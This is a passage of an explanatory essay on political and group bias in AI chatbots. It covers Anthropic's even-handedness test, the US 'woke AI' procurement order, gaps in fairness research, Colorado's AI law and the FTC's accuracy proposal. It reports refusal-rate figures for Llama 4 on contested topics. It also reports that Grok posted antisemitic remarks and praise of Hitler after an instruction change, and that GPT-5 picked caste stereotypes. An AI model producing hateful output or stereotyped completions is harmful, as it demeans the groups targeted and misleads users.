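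GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on 92% of the pairs checked, which eases the concern about using Claude to grade itself. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The set-up of the comparison is a bigger problem, because Anthropic gave its own models standing instructions to be balanced but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results. The published scores also don't show which side got the worse answers, which is what the critics most want to know.

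Anthropic had a political reason to publish its test. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had accused it of trying to bring in "woke AI" through regulation in Democratic states. Fortune (2025) noted that the test appeared as the administration stepped up its campaign on the issue. But Anthropic says it has trained Claude on traits such as political fairness since early 2024 and has reported bias results for its models since February 2025, so its work on slant began before President Trump's order of July 2025.

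Anthropic's newest models score too close to the maximum for the test to find much difference. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all scored 99%, though it found no published details of how many pairs Anthropic used or which model graded them. The site tried 36 pairs of its own on Sonnet and Haiku, and an outside model judged 34 to 36 of them even-handed. These results are consistent with a high score, but the sample is too small to confirm 99%.

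When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics because of the text available on the internet. It also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for an earlier model. In Anthropic's test, however, Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate of the six models (9%) and the lowest score for even-handedness (66%). That low score may partly depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that GPT-5 and Claude, as graders, disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

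xAI tried to correct the slant with instructions. In July 2025 it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. xAI apologised and removed the instruction about political incorrectness. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, Grok was the only one that had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

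### The order against "woke AI"

The order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025 tells US government agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's example of an ideological dogma is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A model that its developers had tilted to the right would break the same rule, but the example makes clear that the administration had a left-wing slant in mind.

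The ban covers only developers' intentional partisan judgements. If much of the slant comes from training text, as the results for Arya suggest, a company could comply and still sell a model that leans left.

In December 2025, the budget director issued a memo explaining how agencies should apply the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Every seller of a language model must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, including standing instructions, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests using paired political prompts. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo exempts national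 security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

The memo imposes disclosure requirements but does not ban any particular model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). Hickok (2026) argues in Lawfare that the memo is too weak because sellers can evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny.

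Agencies have applied it unevenly. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May on enforcing both principles in its purchases. The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing for much of the government, proposed a stricter contract clause and met resistance. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition that objected that companies cannot guarantee the neutrality of someone else's model when they resell or operate it.

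The final clause, mandatory for new contracts since 19 October 2026, drops the list of principles. It calls for "reasonable efforts" by contractors to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, but the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon issued its own guidance the next day, including template contract language that its buyers can adapt to each purchase.

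Civil liberties groups object to the government deciding what counts as ideological. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but says "ideological content" means different things to different people. She worries that officials could apply the label to views they dislike and then refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter GSA clause leaves less room for political abuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a seller.

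The administration says it is only setting terms for what it buys. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Vought's memo likewise excludes rules about anyone else's use of AI. A government does need to choose its tools, and a tax agency can reasonably refuse a chatbot that lectures taxpayers about politics. But Crowell & Moring point out that the federal government buys so much that it can influence how companies design products for everyone. The defence also doesn't cover officials who act as regulators, as Missouri's attorney general did when he demanded records over chatbots' rankings of Trump.

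### Can a model be neutral?

People who ask for neutrality may want equal treatment of mirrored requests, a balance of viewpoints or factual accuracy, and a model can't always provide all three. If one user asks for evidence that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election and another asks for evidence that it did not, equal treatment calls for two answers of similar depth and strength. But courts and recounts found no fraud large enough to change the result, so a model can match the answers only by inflating one or weakening the other. If a user asks whether fraud decided the election, the accurate answer is no, which does not give both positions the equal weight that balance would require.

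The federal order calls for both truth-seeking and neutrality, but Vought's memo gives no rule for cases where they conflict. It says only that truth-seeking will probably matter more for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

Accuracy can't settle questions about values, and giving both sides of them is also awkward. When Schaul tested models on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, alongside the case against. Treating conquest as one of two respectable options is itself a political choice, and many scholars argue that middle positions tend to favour whoever is already stronger. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups.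 But most users may not share her priorities, since people in the 2025 survey preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that complete political neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it. They suggested, among other things, presenting a range of reasonable views, declining some requests and being open about a model's leanings. This approach is more practical than demanding a model with no viewpoint, and it would let a chatbot answer the election question plainly while setting out several positions on the death penalty. Developers would still have to decide which views count as reasonable, and people on the left and right would often disagree with their decisions, for example over transgender athletes in women's sport.

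## Is there a good reason to protect some groups more than others?

Fairness researchers concentrate on a few traits. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 papers on bias in software that learns from data. About four in five dealt with age, gender, race or country, while religion and class each accounted for less than 2.5%. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 36 datasets used in 142 papers, none of which recorded religion, belief or political opinion. Three datasets recorded disability or health, but no experiment used that information. The same paper cites a count showing that papers at two fairness conferences mentioned race and gender about ten times as often as religion, disability, class or sexual orientation.

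Attention is uneven, as the critics say, but the pattern only partly matches their account. The neglected groups include conservatives and the poor, but also Muslims, disabled people and gay people, whom progressives usually want to protect.

### Ideology, law and available data

American law is one likely reason that fairness research covers some groups and not others. Simson and colleagues compared lists of protected traits and found political opinion in the human rights documents of the UN, Africa, Southeast Asia and the EU, but not in US lending law. That law also omits wealth, though it protects people who receive public assistance. A researcher who takes a list of traits from American law will therefore leave out conservatives and most poor people, even without any hostility towards them.

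Every law in the comparison covers religion, so a lack of legal protection does not explain why religion is missing from the data. EU privacy law restricts collecting data on religion and health. In the United States, a law that makes mortgage lenders report data for detecting discrimination does not require data on religion.

Neither explanation works well for class. Many datasets contain income or similar information, but researchers seldom treat it as a trait to protect. Often they try to predict it instead, as in the field's most popular exercise, which is to guess people's incomes from a dataset called Adult. Simson and colleagues add that people tend to see wealth and poverty as a matter of individual merit, which discourages researchers from measuring bias against the poor. If they are correct, the neglect of the poor comes partly from an assumption more common on the right than on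 the left.

These surveys counted papers and datasets but didn't cover researchers' reasons for choosing their topics, so ideology could still play a part. Researchers who share a political outlook have little reason to notice that a dataset lacks a column for political opinion.

In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues drew on 36 interviews to argue that AI fairness methods also rely on Western assumptions. One is that data about a person describes that person, which is often untrue in India because women share phones with their families. Another is that race and gender are the divisions that matter most, when in India caste and religion can matter as much.

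Developers still seem to overlook caste. In 2025 MIT Technology Review gave GPT-5 a set of 105 sentences to complete with either "Dalit", a name for people at the bottom of the caste order, or "Brahmin", the group at the top. The model chose the stereotype in 80 of them. The field mostly follows disadvantage that Americans have documented in their own country. This is awkward for defenders who say that it follows documented disadvantage in general, because few disadvantages have a longer record than caste.

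### The argument from disadvantage

The defence of protecting some groups more than others starts from a disagreement about what discrimination law is for. Under the anticlassification view, the law forbids sorting people by traits such as race, so rejecting a white applicant for being white is as wrong as rejecting a black applicant for being black. Under the antisubordination view, for which the legal scholar Owen Fiss made an influential case in 1976, the law forbids practices that keep a group in an inferior position. Someone who accepts this second view can treat a programme that helps black applicants very differently from one that excludes them, although both take race into account.

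A second part of the defence is that the same act can harm different groups differently. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, gives the example of calling someone "articulate", which can insult a black person by implying surprise but is unlikely to insult a member of another group. She also criticises a well-known test of stereotypes that counts "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the usual stereotype is the opposite, because its developers inserted every group into every sentence. Wang asks researchers to justify applying a method designed for one kind of discrimination to another. She does not want a separate method for every group, and accepts that one measure may suit all of them for something like pay gaps.

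This is a fair objection to some swap tests. In his moderation study, Rozado assumed that an insult means the same thing whichever group it names, and sometimes it doesn't. But the objection is weak against his hiring study, because changing the name on a CV doesn't make the CV stronger or weaker.

Wang, Michelle Phan, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo go further in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), arguing that a model should sometimes distinguish between groups. They wrote about 16,000 questions to test whether ten models did so when appropriate. Some concern facts, such as that the American military draft applies to men and not to women. Others concern values, such as whether calling Muslims terrorists is more harmful than calling girls terrorists. They found that common methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising such differences.

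The questions about facts should be uncontroversial, since it is wrong to answer that women must register for the draft. The questions about values are harder to defend as a test, because a model can fail for giving answers that conflict with the test writers' views. Wang and her co-authors separate the two kinds for this reason.

### Facebook's hate speech rules

Facebook tried both approaches. In 2017 ProPublica published internal training material showing that the company's moderators protected all races and both sexes alike. These rules ignored history and produced a result that almost nobody would choose. They covered attacks on "white men", because race and sex were both protected traits, but not attacks on "black children", because age was unprotected and adding an unprotected trait to a protected one removed the protection.

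Facebook changed course in 2020. In December, the Washington Post reported that the company was adjusting its automated systems to prioritize detecting abuse of black people, Muslims, Jews, gay and transgender people and people of more than one race. The systems would give less priority to remarks such as "men are pigs". Contempt for men or white people still broke the rules, and moderators could remove it if users complained. According to documents the Post described a year later, about 90% of the posts liable to removal under the old approach had expressed contempt or disgust for white people or men.

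Facebook had a practical reason for the change, because if mild insults to men take up most of its software's capacity, less is left for the abuse that drives people off the site. But the company could have ranked posts by severity without naming any groups, putting a threat above a joke whoever the target was. By using the target's group to estimate severity, it also gave less priority to some serious abuse of white people. The defenders' argument justifies considering how an insult affects its target, but it doesn't show that a list of groups is the best way to judge that.

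### Objections to the defence

One objection to remedies for groups is that they burden individuals. If an employer favours women in a trade that once excluded them, the man who is turned down did not exclude anyone, and the woman who is hired may never have suffered from the exclusion. The Supreme Court sided with this objection in 2023 when it struck down racial preferences in university admissions. "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it," Chief Justice Roberts wrote. The objection applies to preferences in selection, but many fairness measures, such as making face analysis more accurate for black women, don't involve such preferences.

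Defenders also apply their principle unevenly. If structural disadvantage decides who deserves attention, the poor should be near the top of the list, because poverty damages people's health, education and treatment by the courts, as Simson and colleagues point out. Yet class is among the least studied traits, and OpenAI's 2023 filter gave little protection to the poor or the elderly. This is a good reason to doubt that the principle alone produced the current priorities, but not to reject the principle. To be consistent, defenders would need to study class more.

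The hardest problem is deciding whose disadvantage counts. Wang describes a long dispute among theorists of oppression about which kind is fundamental, with Karl Marx arguing for class and the philosopher Charles Mills for race. She also notes that white supremacists have used the language of minority rights to present themselves as victims, so a group's own account of its position isn't enough to decide whether it is disadvantaged. Evidence helps, but a group may be ahead in one setting and behind in another. In the United States, for example, men hold most senior jobs in many industries, while women earn most university degrees. A company that sets different rules for different groups has to make these judgements repeatedly, and the people harmed by its mistakes usually had no say in the decisions.

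### Colorado's 2024 law

American employment law mostly protects traits rather than particular groups. Employers may not reject anyone, including white people and men, because of race or sex. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that plaintiffs from a majority group do not need stronger evidence than others. Age is an exception, since federal law protects only workers aged 40 or over from age discrimination.

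Colorado's 2024 AI act followed the general pattern. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a mortgage. The definition covered unlawful treatment or impact that disfavoured any person because of race, sex, religion, age, disability and several other traits. A tool that marked down either men or women because of their sex would have broken the act. The list did not include political opinion or class.

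However, the act exempted the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The exemption covered outreach and did not authorise an employer to hire by race, which federal law would still forbid. It named no groups either, so it could have covered a campaign to attract men to nursing. But the aim of redressing historical discrimination favoured groups with a history of exclusion, and a company that used AI to recruit more white applicants would have struggled to qualify. The critics' charge of one-sidedness fits this clause better than the rest of the act.

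xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026, arguing that the act was unconstitutional. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It alleged that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection in two ways, by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, said that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

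### The dispute over disparate impact

The first of those allegations matters beyond Colorado. Conservatives have long argued that a ban on disparate impact pushes employers towards the discrimination that other laws forbid. An employer who may be liable for unequal results has a reason to track results by race and adjust them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because no black candidate scored high enough for promotion and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the white and Hispanic firefighters who passed. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact rules are compatible with equal protection. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcing such rules low priority.

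Supporters reply that these rules prohibit only unjustified disparities, and that an employer can comply without hiring by race. When the power company in *Griggs* had to drop its diploma requirement, white applicants without diplomas benefited too. The rules also catch prejudice that people hide or don't notice, as Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in a 2015 housing case. This matters more with AI, because a model can learn to use a postcode or a gap in employment as a stand-in for race or sex without anyone intending it.

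But AI also strengthens the conservative objection. A diploma requirement is a single rule that an employer can drop for everyone, but a machine-learning model may combine thousands of details, none of which causes the disparity alone. Developers who want to reduce the disparity may have to take each group's results into account when they train the model. Courts have not settled whether that amounts to classifying people by race.

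The Justice Department's statement also quotes an official who says that laws like Colorado's force models to "produce false results". This can happen where two groups really do differ in the outcome a model predicts, because equalising the results may then make some predictions worse, as the mathematics of the COMPAS dispute showed. But the criticism holds only if the model's original answers were true. If a model changes its choice when two candidates' names are swapped, removing its preference for certain names brings its answers closer to the candidates' qualifications.

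### The replacement law

The court never ruled on these arguments. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred Colorado from penalising violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The attorney general had agreed to the pause because legislators were already working on amendments. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, and the original act never took effect.

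The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so the diversity exemption from that duty is no longer needed. It also drops compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. Anyone who gets an unfavourable result can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision. As Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains, the state's existing discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with these systems. Rejected applicants of any race therefore get more information to help them challenge a decision, but companies no longer have to look for bias in advance.

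The replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the lawsuit may resume around then. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction once the state adopts final rules under either version of the law. Those rules were still in draft on 26 October, when Crenshaw (2026) asked for more time on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The attorney general has promised to focus initially on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise isn't binding.

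### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

Federal officials have also used consumer protection rules to attack such laws. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI, which Trump had requested in an executive order the previous December. The FTC argues that AI companies advertise their products as tools that give the best answer they can, so customers reasonably expect accuracy. It concludes that a company that secretly steers the answers towards an ideological goal deceives those customers and breaks the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

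The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) names Colorado as a state that appears to coerce companies into such steering, and says federal law overrides conflicting state laws. The FTC acknowledges that Colorado narrowed its law but thinks the new version raises many of the same concerns, because the threat of liability could still lead developers to alter their models. It also accepts that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about what its model aims to do.

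Civil rights and free speech groups oppose the plan. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment that eight other organisations signed, urges the FTC to withdraw the plan. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains that the proposal does not identify one deceived consumer and argues that it ignores Supreme Court rulings that extend free speech protection to new media such as video games.

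The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was more sympathetic to the aim. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), it agrees that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue but considers the focus on companies' own manipulation and misleading claims too narrow. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final statement.

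Like the order against "woke AI", the proposal would in principle apply to a slant in either direction. It suits cases where the answer can be checked, such as the race of the Founding Fathers in a picture, but gives much less guidance on hiring tools. A developer who corrects a model that marks down black men or favors women is steering its output. Whether that reduces or restores accuracy depends on how well the tool identified good workers before the change. The FTC would need evidence about the workers to judge this, because the developer's motives would not show how accurate the tool was.
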